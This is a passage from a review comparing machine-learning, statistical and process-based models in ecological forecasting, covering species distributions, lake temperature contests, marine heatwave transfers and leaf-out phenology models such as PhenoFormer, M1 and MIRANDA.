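The adapted TabPFN has the largest lead in these benchmarks, but its extra training included survey results for other species in the same six regions, while the other models learned only from casual records and background points. TabPFN could therefore have learned how surveys differ from casual records. Two results fit this explanation. Before the extra training, its AUC was 0.150 lower on surveys than on data like its training data, and afterwards it was 0.068 lower. Its lead was also largest in Canada, where Valavi and colleagues say the casual records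 are strongly biased.

Leaving TabPFN aside, a well-fitted random forest has a consistent but modest advantage. Its AUC was 0.019 to 0.025 higher than the GLM's and 0.010 to 0.021 higher than the GAM's, which means it ranked 10 to 25 more pairs correctly per 1,000 pairs of an occupied and an empty site. AUC varied far more between regions, with the adapted TabPFN scoring about 0.83 in South America but less than 0.67 in Canada.

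### The lake forecasts of 2023

Species benchmarks test predictions for other places rather than for the future, and AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. The NEON lake contest tested both the forecasts and their stated uncertainty. Olsson and colleagues grouped the 28 submitted models using the classes the teams had reported.

| Class of model | Models forecasting water temperature | Models that beat the day-of-year baseline |
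|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | 3 |
| Process-based | 8 | 4 |
| Combinations of several models | 4 | 2 |
| Empirical (statistical and time-series) | 13 | 1 |

The three best models were all process-based, although the machine-learning models do seem to have beaten the statistical ones. The top model used the General Lake Model and beat the baseline by 0.22 °C. XGBoost came fourth and the random forest fifth.

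The ranking also changed with the forecast horizon. The General Lake Model was best for the first 16 days. The random forest was best at 30 days but second-worst of the ten successful models at one to four days. XGBoost was the only model to beat the day-of-year baseline at every horizon. Olsson and colleagues think the process-based models may have lost their lead after about ten days because the weather forecasts that drove them became less accurate, but they did not test this directly.

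For dissolved oxygen, 6 of 14 submitted models beat the baseline. The best were the random forest, the lasso and XGBoost. Their advantage was at most 0.08 mg/L. Nobody submitted a process-based model for oxygen, so the comparison is only between machine learning and empirical models.

The division between machine-learning and statistical models is debatable. The lasso is a penalised linear regression, which limits complexity but isn't very flexible. Prophet, the only empirical model that beat the temperature baseline, adds a trend to repeating seasonal cycles, and Olsson and colleagues label it machine learning in one of their tables. If the lasso counts as statistical, both machine-learning models and two of the 14 statistical ones beat the baseline. If the lasso remains in the machine-learning group and Prophet joins it, all four machine-learning models and none of the 12 statistical ones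 do.

Many of the models were also closely related. The four successful process-based entries came from two lake models, each run with and without a routine that corrects the simulation using the latest measurements. Many of the 13 empirical models shared a structure and differed only in their inputs, so together they provide much less evidence than 13 independent models would.

#### Inputs and uncertainty

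Successful models often had better information. Of the 19 models that used air temperature forecasts, nine beat the baseline, compared with one of the nine models that did not use them. But the forecasts were not enough on their own, since the other ten models that used them lost to the baseline. At most six of those ten can have been process-based models or combinations, so at least four were empirical.

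Teams also differed in how they estimated uncertainty. Some only ran their model with each of the 31 weather forecasts and used the spread of the results. That spread leaves out errors in the lake model itself and is usually narrow for the next few days, when the weather forecasts agree. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, but the forecast states a standard deviation of σ. Its expected CRPS is then

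√[2(s² + σ²)/π] − σ/√π.

If s is 1 °C, a forecast that correctly gives s as 1 °C has an expected CRPS of 0.56 °C, and one that gives it as 0.2 °C has an expected CRPS of 0.70 °C. Their central predictions are equally good, so the 0.14 °C difference comes entirely from overconfidence. That difference is more than half of the best model's lead over the baseline.

The contest results showed a similar pattern. The random forest and the lasso accounted only for uncertainty in the weather, and their skill relative to the baseline improved over roughly the first week. During that week, the weather forecasts spread out and the lake forecasts became less overconfident, though their bias also fell. XGBoost, which also included an estimate of its own error, did better than both at short horizons. Six of the eight models that accounted for all five sources of uncertainty beat the baseline, but all six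 were process-based models or combinations containing them, so the benefit of physics can't be separated from the benefit of accounting for more sources of uncertainty.

Norberg and colleagues saw a related problem in the species data. The models with the most precise predictions tended to do worst on other measures, and a comparison based on AUC alone would not have shown this.

#### How familiar were the lakes?

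The models gained most over the day-of-year baseline at the two unusually warm North Dakota lakes, where the ten successful ones on average beat it for the full 30 days. At the four lakes in the contiguous United States where temperatures stayed closer to their historical values, they beat it for at most the first 12 days. On average across all the submitted models in each class, both machine-learning and process-based models generally did worse than the baseline at three of those four lakes.

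The warm spring in North Dakota was unusual for the date, but the relationship between air and water temperature may not have changed. A model that had learned this relationship could use the warm weather forecast, which the calendar average ignores. The large gains there are good evidence for using current weather, but weaker evidence that flexible models cope with conditions they have never seen.

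### Flexibility, complexity control or better inputs?

Flexibility did help when complexity control stayed roughly the same. In the benchmark by Valavi and colleagues, the lasso and MaxNet, a newer version of MaxEnt, used the same kind of penalty and the same underlying software, but MaxNet could fit a wider range of response curves and predicted better. The lake comparison is rougher. The random forest and the lasso both used air temperature and represented only weather uncertainty. The forest ranked fifth for water temperature and the lasso tenth. For oxygen, however, the lasso was among the leaders, so a linear relationship must have captured much of what these models could predict.

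Controlling complexity without adding flexibility helped less. In the same benchmark, penalised regressions did slightly better than stepwise regressions, but the differences were not statistically significant. Penalties mattered more in the data used by Norberg and colleagues, where many species were rare. The default random forest, which was flexible but had too little complexity control, did worse than the penalised regressions. These comparisons support Pichler and Hartig's view that the advantage comes from combining flexibility with complexity control, provided there are enough records.

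They do not support giving that combination most of the credit for accurate forecasts. For the plant network, choosing better places to treat as absences improved AUC more than replacing a GLM with a random forest did. In the lake contest, models that used physical knowledge and weather forecasts predicted best for the first two weeks. Teams chose their own inputs, so it is unclear how much of the lake result comes from inputs alone. Olsson and colleagues suggest running the same models with and without each input, which would show whether the 13 empirical models did badly because they were too rigid or because many of them lacked useful inputs.

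## Does the advantage survive in new places and climates?

Under familiar conditions, a well-fitted random forest ranks slightly more sites correctly than a regression does, but it can lose that lead when conditions change. Suppose the forest has an AUC of 0.75 in the training region and the regression has 0.72. If both score 0.65 in another region, the forest has lost its advantage, but both models are still somewhat useful. If both score 0.5, neither ranks sites better than guessing. Critics of flexible models expect a third result, in which the regression outperforms the forest.

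### Sardine and anchovy in a marine heatwave

Between 2014 and 2016, a marine heatwave made the sea surface off the west coast of North America up to 6 °C warmer than usual. *Predictability of Species Distributions Deteriorates Under Novel Environmental Conditions* (Muhling, Brodie and colleagues, 2020) used the heatwave to test models of where Pacific sardine and northern anchovy live in the California Current, which flows south along that coast. The study modelled the adults and larvae of each species separately, using records from 1,777 trawl hauls for adults and from surveys with finer nets for larvae.

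The researchers compared five kinds of model. Three were machine-learning models: boosted trees, random forests and small neural networks. The fourth was a GAM with the same inputs, including sea temperature, currents, wind, chlorophyll and the size of the fish stock. The fifth and simplest was a thermal niche model, a GAM whose only environmental input was sea surface temperature. Its curve could rise and fall only once. The researchers also fitted versions with latitude, longitude and month added, and versions with only those three inputs.

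They trained each model on a random half of the data from 2003 to 2013, then tested it on the other half and on data from 2014 to 2018. They repeated this for ten random splits. On the held-back data from 2003 to 2013, AUC was generally above 0.7 for all four groups. It was much lower for 2014 to 2018, and for adult sardine it fell to about 0.5. Only the models of larval anchovy remained reasonably good.

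Machine learning did no better than the GAMs in the later years, but it had little advantage in the earlier period either, when the two scored about the same. The thermal model's ranking changed more. It was often weaker than the others from 2003 to 2013, but from 2014 to 2018 it was among the best for adult sardine, adult anchovy and larval anchovy.

This is weaker support for simple models than it first appears. The best models of adult sardine were barely better than guessing, and the thermal model's average AUC for adult anchovy was below 0.7. Larval anchovy stayed predictable mainly because anchovy kept spawning in the same two areas, so models that included location did well. The thermal model's success with larvae probably came more from latitude and longitude than from its simple temperature curve.

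#### How much skill was left

The models also kept more skill than an AUC of 0.5 suggests. When Muhling and colleagues scored the predictions in 2° by 2° squares, the average AUC for adult sardine rose above 0.75 for the versions of the GAM and thermal model without location, but stayed below 0.75 for all the machine-learning models. The models correctly predicted a northward shift in spring, though they underestimated its size. The smoother GAM and thermal model were therefore still useful for a manager who only needs to know which stretch of coast the fish will use, and may have had an advantage over the machine-learning models.

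Changes in the surveys also lowered the scores. The later trawls covered less of the water where the fish had always been absent. Models can easily distinguish those empty stations from occupied ones, so leaving them out lowers the AUC even if the model is just as good. When the researchers added artificial empty stations in those places, AUC generally rose, especially for adults. Skill also varied by season. For larval sardine, the boosted trees, GAMs and thermal models that included location averaged above 0.75 in summer but generally scored below 0.6 in spring.

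#### Novelty or overfitting?

A model that has overfitted its training years should do badly in any other years, whether or not they are unusual. Muhling and colleagues therefore reversed the test, training the models on half of the data from 2008 to 2018, which included the heatwave, and predicting 2003 to 2007, when temperatures were close to average. Skill in the withheld years was generally higher than in the first experiment, and the models predicted larval sardine well. The researchers conclude that most of the loss of skill in the first experiment came from new conditions and the fishes' unexpected responses to them.

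Some losses remained in the reversed test. Most AUCs for adults were still below 0.75, and the adult anchovy models again did much worse in the withheld early years than in the training years. Anchovy had been scarce in the early years, and there had been less summer trawling. Still, the first experiment provides separate evidence against overfitting as the main cause, because the thermal model, which is too simple to overfit much, also failed on adult sardine.

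The link between temperature and where sardine lived had changed. Before the heatwave, trawls caught sardine mostly in water between 10 and 18 °C, and every model predicted that they would be rare in warmer water. In the later period, trawls in the south caught them in water as warm as 21.7 °C. Sardine also became less common in the south at 10 to 15 °C, temperatures that the training data covered well, possibly because the fish migrated differently or because the population had become younger. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only water below 16.7 °C, AUC for the later years stayed below 0.6, so extrapolation to high temperatures can explain only part of the failure.

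When the researchers used older larval surveys to extend the training data back to 1980, forecast skill from 2014 to 2018 fell slightly, even though the longer record added several warm El Niño years.

Data from the heatwave did help. When Muhling and colleagues trained the models on a random half of all the years from 2003 to 2018, random forests and boosted trees mostly kept good skill throughout, and usually did better than the GAMs, neural networks and thermal models. This supports the argument that flexible models can learn how a relationship changes if the record includes the change, but random splits tend to favour tree-based models.

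Sardine are also a difficult case because they migrate and can tolerate a wide range of temperatures. Muhling and colleagues note that a similar study of marine mammals in the same waters found higher skill during the heatwave.

### When a model does worse than guessing

In a larger study of trees, Charney and colleagues (2021) tested predictions in new regions instead of new years. *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* used 286,551 forest plots in the western United States and 108 tree species. For each species, the researchers divided the map into quarters at the median latitude and longitude of its records, trained 11 methods on one quarter, and predicted the quarter diagonally opposite. One of the 11 methods averaged the others. The only inputs were 19 measures of climate.

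Within the training quarter, the average AUC was above 0.7 for every method. In the opposite quarter, the median was still near 0.7 for most methods, so the typical transfer was still useful. But 21% of transfers for the GLM, 31% for the GAM and 35% for the random forest did worse than chance. Charney and colleagues point out that a manager who used a map from one of these failed transfers to choose a reserve might protect fewer of the trees than by choosing land at random.

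A model can do worse than guessing if its training data cover only one side of a species' response. Suppose a tree is most common where the average temperature is 8 °C, and the training quarter ranges from 2 to 7 °C. The tree becomes more common as the temperature rises in that quarter, but less common as it rises in the opposite quarter, which ranges from 9 to 14 °C. A model that continues the upward trend ranks the new plots in reverse order, so its AUC is close to zero. A model that levels off at 7 °C gives every new plot the same prediction, so its AUC is 0.5. Both predict the tree throughout the new quarter, where much of the land is too warm for it. Charney and colleagues found this kind of extreme overprediction with almost every method.

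Charney and colleagues found no significant difference between methods in how well predictions held up across geographic distance, but the generalized linear model (GLM) had the largest share of transfers that beat chance. The GLM predicted worse when the researchers removed strongly correlated climate variables, so its lead depended partly on the choice of inputs. The random forest ranked much higher within the training quarter than outside it, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting. All the methods used default settings, and tuning might have changed the ranking.

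Accuracy fell as the climate of the test plots became less like that of the training plots, and this difference mattered more than geographic distance or the choice of algorithm. GAMs performed best on average in this part of the analysis, but their performance declined more steeply than that of most other methods.

Field surveys of the tiger mosquito *Aedes albopictus* at the edge of its invaded range support GAMs somewhat more strongly. In *Field validation of multiple species distribution models shows variation in performance*, GAMs and MaxEnt were the most consistently accurate where the models disagreed, although the GAM had a lower AUC than the machine-learning methods on held-back data. Part of this reversal may come from the change of measure, because the field test scored the predicted probabilities instead of using AUC. Every model ranked sites less well when the test data came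 from townships left out of training.

### Predicting too much or too little

Real species may be absent from suitable places because they have never reached them, so a model's failure in a new region is hard to interpret. Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, avoided this problem by inventing 16 species whose climatic needs they knew exactly. They summarised Eurasia's climates with three variables and defined each species' niche as a sphere in the space of those variables. They divided the continent into six regions with equal shares of the places where the species could live, trained 11 algorithms on one region and tested them on the other five.

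The researchers sorted the test sites into three groups. Some had climates like those in the training region. Others had climate values within the training range but in new combinations. For example, a site might be hot and wet when the training region had only hot, dry places and cool, wet ones. The rest had at least one climate value outside the training range.

Their score was the true skill statistic,

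TSS = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of suitable sites that the model identifies and specificity is the share of unsuitable sites that it correctly rejects. Zero is no better than chance. All the algorithms did well in familiar climates and worse as the climates became less familiar. When climate values were outside the training range, six of the 11 had almost no skill left, but GLMs, GAMs, boosted trees and MaxEnt still did better than chance.

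Two models can have the same TSS while making opposite mistakes. A model that finds 90% of suitable sites but rejects only 30% of unsuitable ones has a TSS of 0.2, as does one that finds only 20% of suitable sites but rejects every unsuitable one. In new climates, MaxEnt tended to predict species over too wide an area. Most of the algorithms that lost their skill missed suitable sites instead, largely because they predicted that species could not live outside the climates where they had been recorded. Someone searching for an invasive species might prefer a model that predicts too wide an area, while someone choosing where to plant a rare species might prefer one that misses some suitable sites.

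The table compares these results with those for the western trees. An envelope model predicts that a species is present only within the range of climates where people have recorded it.

| Method | Share of tree transfers that beat chance (Charney and colleagues) | Skill outside the training range of climates (Qiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 79% | better than chance |
| Boosted trees | 71% | better than chance |
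| GAM | 69% | better than chance |
| MaxEnt | 68% | better than chance |
| Random forest | 65% | not tested |
| Neural network | 64% | not tested |
| Range envelope | 46% | close to zero |
| GARP, a genetic algorithm | not tested | close to zero |

Boosted trees and GARP are both machine-learning methods, but in Qiao's simulation one kept some skill and the other lost nearly all of it. How a method handles unfamiliar conditions predicted its performance better than whether it is classed as statistics or machine learning.

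The GLM also came closest to recovering the true niches. This is evidence for a simple model, but the niches were spheres, a regular shape that probably suited the GLM's simple curves. Qiao and colleagues warn against optimism about the GLM because infinitely many niches could fit the data from one region.

Chen, Liang and Feng compared a regression with a random forest in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*. They simulated responses made up of linear terms, squares and products, then changed either the range of the inputs or the correlation between them. Prediction errors doubled when the inputs moved moderately outside the training range, and also when the correlation changed by a very large amount. The random forest generally had larger errors than the regression. But the researchers knew which inputs mattered and what form the response took. They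 recommend the regression as the safer choice only when the true inputs are known, and few ecologists know them when they start a forecast.

### How much of a species' climate range the data cover

Qiao and colleagues also trained their algorithms on up to five of the six regions at once. All the algorithms improved as the data covered more of each species' niche, but their ranking changed. MaxEnt was among the better algorithms when trained on one region, because its broad predictions included suitable places that others missed. When trained on five regions, it was among the worst, while GLMs, GAMs and boosted trees were among the best. The best algorithm for a transfer can therefore depend on how much of the niche the training data cover, which is unknown for a real species.

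Evidence from ticks suggests that coverage over time matters too. *Days of Future Passed* (Estrada-Peña, 2026) used 65,868 dated records of four tick species, collected between 1961 and 2025. It trained boosted trees and MaxEnt on the climate and records of one decade, then predicted where people would find the ticks in later decades.

The main score was the Boyce index, which needs only presence records. It divides a map into classes of predicted suitability and compares each class's share of the new records with its share of the background area. The index approaches 1 if records become steadily more concentrated as predicted suitability rises. Zero means the model's predictions were no better than chance, and a negative value means the ticks turned up mostly where the model had predicted poor conditions.

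Choosing models by their performance in the training period would have tended to select the poorer forecasts of later decades. Models trained on one or a few decades had higher sensitivity and specificity within those decades, but a much lower Boyce index on later ones. Models trained on several decades performed worse in training but best on later decades.

Boosted trees transferred better than MaxEnt. Only one run with boosted trees had a negative Boyce index, while about half of the MaxEnt models scored below 0.5. The study had no classical statistical model, so it cannot show whether machine learning kept its advantage over one. But Estrada-Peña limited MaxEnt to linear terms, squares and products, which made it much like a penalised regression. The more flexible method therefore transferred better in this comparison.

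Estrada-Peña argues that coverage of the climatic niche mattered more than the number of records. The evidence is a positive relationship between the Boyce index and Schoener's *D*, which here measures the overlap between the suitability maps from the older model and a model trained on records from the later decade. The later model fits those records, so an older model that produces a similar map will almost inevitably predict them well too. The relationship is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of coverage than it seems, though Estrada-Peña's argument is plausible and agrees with Qiao's simulation.

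Some of the change also came from where people looked for ticks. Depending on the species, between 37% and 67% of the records date from 2020 to 2025. A model trained on records from the 1960s could fail in a later decade because ticks had spread, because the climate had changed, or because people had begun searching places where ticks had always lived.

### When new temperatures do little harm

Unfamiliar conditions do not always make predictions worse. In *Species distribution model predictability doesn't always decline under novel temperature conditions*, Allyn, Brodie and colleagues (2024) used real sea temperatures to simulate a resident and a seasonally migrating cold-blooded animal in both the California Current and the continental shelf of the northeastern United States. They trained boosted trees on data from 1985 to 2004 and made predictions for each month from 2005 to 2020.

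Overall, performance fell as temperatures became less familiar, and it began to fall before the new conditions were distinguishable from the old ones. But it sometimes rose when the new temperatures were close to the species' optimum.

One likely reason is that boosted trees repeat the prediction from the edge of their data, which is a good guess where the true response is nearly flat. Suppose the probability of finding an animal at temperature T is proportional to

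exp[−(T − 18)²/18],

so it peaks at 18 °C, where the value is 1. If the training data stop at 17 °C, a model that has learned the curve up to that point predicts 0.95 at 19 °C, and the true value is also 0.95. If the data stop at 21 °C, the model predicts 0.61 at 23 °C, but the true value is only 0.25. Both forecasts are 2 °C beyond the record. The first is correct because the optimum lies midway between the edge of the data and the new temperature, and the second is more than twice too high.

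This exception applies only if the species' response stays the same. Allyn and colleagues fixed the response curves, so their simulated animals could not change their preferences as the real sardine appeared to do. They also tested only boosted trees, so although their results show when a flexible model can keep its skill in new temperatures, a GAM or a regression might have done as well or better.

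### Known animals and unseen ones

A new individual can differ from a model's training data as much as a new climate does. *MoveBench* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of where wild animals would be after one hour, 12 hours, one day and seven days. Its data contain 2.6 million GPS locations from more than 800 animals of 110 species. One test used later movements of the animals in the training data, and the other used new animals from the same populations.

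The simplest trained model was a linear step selection function. It scores each place an animal could reach next using a weighted sum of environmental conditions and features of the movement, such as distance. The researchers compared it with three neural networks: a version of the same model with a small network in place of the weighted sum; deepSSF, which processes the surrounding landscape as an image; and MoveFormer, which uses several past movements and is trained on all the studies together. The main baseline was a correlated random walk, which reproduces an animal's usual step lengths and turns but does not use information about its surroundings.

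They scored the forecasts with the energy score, which extends the CRPS from a single quantity to locations on a map. If y is where the animal went and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast,

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

and lower is better. Take an animal that is equally likely to go to either of two waterholes 10 km apart. A forecast that puts it at the midpoint is always 5 km out and scores 5. A forecast that gives each waterhole a probability of one half scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the score rewards a forecaster for recognising both possibilities.

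The neural networks did not consistently beat the linear model, even for animals in their training data. No method was best for every type of animal and every forecast length. Most methods usually beat the random walk when predicting later movements of the training animals, but not consistently when predicting movements of unseen animals. deepSSF performed best overall on the training animals but worst on the unseen ones. It seems to have learned habits specific to the training animals, which were misleading for others.

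So a forecaster who tested these models only on known animals would have picked the worst one for new animals. Testing on later dates is not enough if the model must also predict for different individuals. MoveFormer had the best average across the two tests. Learning from many species may have helped, but Kay and colleagues also gave it a longer history of each animal's movements, so it is unclear which made the difference.

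Satellite embeddings were the best inputs on average. These are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise how a place looks over a year. Adding 96 conventional environmental measurements did not improve most of the methods further. In *OCELOT* (2026), a neural model of the distributions of 100,000 species, embeddings from the same system improved extrapolation by 51% over models that used only coordinates. Earlier researchers had concluded that environmental inputs added almost nothing to coordinates, but they had tested only interpolation. Coordinates substitute well for environmental data between known sites, and they remained useful for larval anchovy because the spawning areas stayed in place. But a model cannot learn from coordinates alone what conditions a species will find in a region without records.

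## Can deep networks match process-based models of spring timing under warming?

The tests in new places and climates mostly compared flexible models with regressions, so we can infer little from them about how process-based models would have performed. Phenology, the timing of seasonal events such as leaf-out, allows a more direct comparison. Observers have recorded leaf-out dates for decades, biologists understand part of the mechanism, and researchers can give a deep network and a process-based model the same daily weather data.

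### How M1 predicts leaf-out

M1, a process-based model that Blümel and Chmielewski introduced in 2012, adds up the warmth of each spring day, gives more weight to longer days, and predicts that leaves will open when the total reaches a threshold. In *R/phenology_models.R*, part of the software that two Swiss studies used to run M1, the total on day t is

F(t) = Σ max(T_d − T_b, 0) × (L_d/10)^k,

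where the sum runs from a start date t₀ to day t, T_d is the temperature on day d, L_d is the hours of daylight and T_b is a base temperature below which nothing accumulates. Leaf-out is the first day on which F(t) reaches a critical value F*. That leaves four parameters to fit for each species: t₀, T_b, k and F*. With a base of 5 °C and k = 2, a 10 °C day adds 5 units if it has 10 hours of daylight and about 8.5 if it has 13.

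The day-length term reduces the response to warming. Suppose the temperature equals the base on 1 March and then rises by 0.1 °C a day, and the threshold is set so that leaves open on 20 April. If every day becomes 1 °C warmer, a model that ignores day length (k = 0) predicts leaf-out roughly nine days earlier. With k = 2 and Swiss day lengths, M1 predicts leaf-out about seven and a half days earlier, because more of the warmth accumulates on short days.

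A linear regression on the average temperature from March to May has no such structure. A warm May changes its prediction even at a site where the leaves opened in April, whereas M1 stops counting warmth at the threshold.

### PhenoFormer against M1 in Switzerland

Sainte Fare Garnot, Spafford and colleagues compared M1 with PhenoFormer, a neural network they designed, in *Deep learning meets tree phenology modeling* (2024). They used 67,800 observations of nine woody species from 175 Swiss sites over up to 70 years. Of these, 43,277 were of leaves or needles emerging in spring, and the rest were of autumn colouring.

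PhenoFormer takes 465 days of data on seven variables, including temperature, precipitation and day length. It is a small transformer, a type of neural network, with about 35,000 parameters. It calculates how much weight to give each day, combines the days using those weights and converts the result into a date. All the models received the actual weather, so the test measured how well they convert weather into dates, not how well they forecast those dates in advance.

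The researchers split the data in four ways. In the first, they assigned each combination of site and year at random. In the second, they held back whole sites, and in the third, they held back randomly chosen years. In the fourth, they trained the models on 1951 to 2002, used 2003 to 2012 to choose the network's settings, and tested on 2013 to 2022. Those test years were 0.9 °C warmer on average than the training years, and spring events came four days earlier. The table gives the typical error (RMSE) in days, averaged over the nine species.

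| Model | Random split | New sites | Random years | Warmer years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhenoFormer, best version | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| M1 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Boosted trees, monthly weather | 8.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| Random forest, monthly weather | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| Linear regression on spring temperature | 9.8 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Average date in the training data | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.3 |

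PhenoFormer was clearly the most accurate model when the training and test climates were alike, but part of its lead came from extra information. Besides weather, the best version used each site's elevation and coordinates and learned from flowering dates. On the random split, a version that used only weather had an error of 8.9 days and led M1 by 0.5 days, compared with 0.9 days for the best version.

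In the warmer years, M1 and PhenoFormer were practically tied, with M1 ahead by 0.1 days over a single ten-year period. PhenoFormer had still lost the 0.9-day lead it held on the random split. Its error rose from 8.5 to 9.0 days, which understates the loss because warm springs seem easier to predict. All eight process-based spring models in the study had lower errors in the warmer years than on the random split. When Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues refitted these models to successive 30-year periods and tested them at other sites, the error was on average 0.7 days lower in the following 30 years than in the 30 years used for fitting.

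The tree-based models did much worse. Boosted trees went from 0.7 days more accurate than M1 to 1.2 days less accurate, and both boosted trees and the random forest had larger errors than a linear model with one input. Critics of flexible models predict this kind of reversal, and here it happened with less than 1 °C of warming. Trees' limited ability to extrapolate probably explains only part of it, since average annual temperatures in the data set ranged from 1.5 to 14.1 °C across sites and years. Most of the later temperatures must have occurred somewhere in Switzerland before 2003, though not at the same sites.

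Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues credit PhenoFormer's greater robustness to its ability to extract patterns from daily weather. Daily data alone did not help boosted trees, which had a higher error with daily weather (10.5 days) than with monthly averages. Training PhenoFormer on all nine species together reduced its error in the warmer years to 9.0 days, compared with 9.3 when a separate model was trained for each species. The researchers suggest that a network trained on several species has to find more general features of the weather, because the same features must work for every species.

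### Using future weather without future dates

In *MIRANDA*, Jiang, Wegner and Sainte Fare Garnot (2026) tried to make PhenoFormer more robust with domain adaptation, which uses labelled examples from one setting and unlabelled examples from another. Here, the labelled examples were past weather with known leaf-out dates, and the unlabelled examples were later weather without the dates. This suits climate forecasting because climate models can simulate the weather of 2080, but nobody can yet observe that year's leaf-out dates.

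Many of these methods train a network to produce internal features with similar distributions in both settings, so that a rule learned in the first should also work in the second. Under warming, this can erase the signal that spring is arriving earlier. PhenoFormer's last step converts its final features into a date, so if those features have the same distribution in both periods, the predicted dates must too, and their average cannot change. In the Swiss data, larch needles emerged 6.2 days earlier in 2013–2022 than in the training years. A network with perfectly aligned final features would therefore predict larch needle emergence about six days too late on average, even if it was accurate on the training years.

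MIRANDA instead aligns the features after the first of two transformer layers, so the second layer can still predict earlier dates from warmer weather.

The method also changes what alignment means. A standard method sorts examples into two groups, old and new, which with this split would treat 2002 and 2003 as opposites but 1951 and 2002 as the same. MIRANDA uses the order of the years. A small second network turns the intermediate features of example i into a vector fᵢ and learns to make vectors from nearby years more similar than vectors from distant years. For each pair of examples i and j, its loss is

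ℓᵢⱼ = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, τ = 0.1, and the sum covers every example k whose year is at least as far from i's as j's is. Take examples from 1990, 1992 and 1970. If the 1990 vector has a similarity of 0.9 to the 1992 vector and 0.5 to the 1970 vector, the loss for the 1990–1992 pair is 0.02. If both similarities are 0.7, so that the features carry no information about which year is closer, it is 0.69.

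The full training objective is

L = L_MSE + λ L_rank,

where L_MSE is the squared error on the known dates, L_rank combines the losses for all the pairs and λ sets the balance. The second network learns to reduce L_rank. A step called gradient reversal flips the sign of that signal before it reaches the first part of PhenoFormer, which therefore learns to increase L_rank by removing traces of the year from its features. Only L_MSE needs leaf-out dates, so the unlabelled later weather can contribute to L_rank.

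The last change is to normalisation. An ordinary transformer rescales each feature vector by its own mean and standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6) and (4, 8, 12) both become (−1.2, 0, 1.2) and the difference in size is lost. For the later weather, MIRANDA's second layer instead uses the running mean and standard deviation of the training examples. If those were 4 and 1.63, the first vector would still become (−1.2, 0, 1.2), but the second would become (0, 2.4, 4.9). Keeping this difference in size lets the network produce values outside the range of its training data.

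#### How much of the gap remains

Jiang and colleagues used the five species with the longest records and tested on three subsets of the data: the years 2013 to 2022, again as a chronological split; the warmest 15% of years, which were 1.23 °C warmer than the training years; and the highest quarter of the data by elevation. They say the elevation split simulates stronger climate change, but high sites are colder and leaves open later there, so it tests extrapolation in the opposite direction from warming.

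| Test data | PhenoFormer RMSE (R²) | MIRANDA RMSE (R²) | M1 RMSE (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2022 | 8.96 (0.50) | 8.97 (0.51) | 8.64 (0.51) |
| Warmest years | 9.56 (0.41) | 9.43 (0.43) | 9.40 (0.45) |
| Highest sites | 11.67 (0.17) | 11.32 (0.22) | 11.56 (0.25) |

How much MIRANDA narrowed the gap between PhenoFormer and M1 depends on the metric. For 2013–2022, its error in days was the same as PhenoFormer's, about a third of a day more than M1's, but its R² equalled M1's. In the warmest years, it cut the gap from 0.16 days to 0.03. At the highest sites, its RMSE was lower than M1's, but its R² was worse and its mean absolute error was slightly higher (8.63 days against 8.53). This suggests that M1 was usually a little closer but made more large errors.

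The remaining gap for 2013–2022 is also smaller than the uncertainty in M1's error. In the 2024 comparison, M1's error for the same five species and test years averages about 9.1 days rather than 8.64. PhenoFormer's best version averaged 9.2. Both studies ran M1 with the same software, so the difference of about half a day between M1's two averages may come from how the model was refitted. A gap of a third of a day is therefore weak evidence that either model is better.

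MIRANDA's components mostly kept adaptation from making predictions worse, and improved only slightly on PhenoFormer without adaptation. A standard method that aligns the final features raised PhenoFormer's error at the highest sites from 11.67 to 14.03 days. Aligning the intermediate features instead reduced the error to 12.04 days, which was still worse than no adaptation. Ranking the years brought it down to 11.54 days, and the new normalisation brought it to 11.32. Before adaptation, the network rarely predicted dates later than day 150 of the year, even where leaves opened later.

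The test was also somewhat easier than a real projection, because MIRANDA adapted to recorded weather from the validation and test periods. To project leaf-out in 2080, it would have to adapt to simulated weather, and it might then adjust to the climate model's errors as well as to the warming.

### Frogs at 64 ponds

Wood frogs spend the winter under leaf litter and move to nearby ponds in early spring to breed. *Meteorology and geography, more than biological traits, drive variation in frog phenology* (Klinges, Freidenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared a process-based model and a random forest against egg-laying dates from 64 ponds in a Connecticut forest between 2000 and 2024.

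Their biophysical model calculates hour by hour how warm, wet and snow-covered the ground is, and how a frog buried in it exchanges heat and water. The simulated frog stays underground until after the 65th day of the year. Before it can emerge, its body must have been above −0.16 °C, the temperature at which frozen frogs begin to thaw, for three days in a row, and the ground must have been free of snow for five days. It emerges once conditions above ground are also suitable.

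The forest had an RMSE of 3.04 days, and the biophysical model had an RMSE of 8.95 days. A null model, which simulated the same frog using the average weather for each calendar day, had an RMSE of 28.69 days.

These numbers make both models look better than they are. The forest was trained on egg-laying dates from the same ponds, and Klinges and colleagues scored it by fivefold cross-validation. Unless the folds kept whole years together, the training data almost always included the same spring at other ponds. The biophysical model was never fitted to the dates, and it predicts when frogs emerge, which comes before egg-laying. The null model is a very weak baseline. The egg-laying dates had a year-to-year standard deviation of about 8.9 days, so predicting the average date every year would have given an error of roughly that size, about the same as the biophysical model's.

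Klinges and colleagues also ran both models for the years before 2000. The standard deviation of the random forest's predictions fell from 8.3 days in the years it was trained on to 4.5 in the earlier years, while the biophysical model's barely changed, from 11.6 to 10.8. They suggest that the forest's predictions may have moved towards the average date, as those of tree-based models often do outside their training data.

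However, smaller variation is not necessarily a fault. If Y is the date and X the weather, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)],

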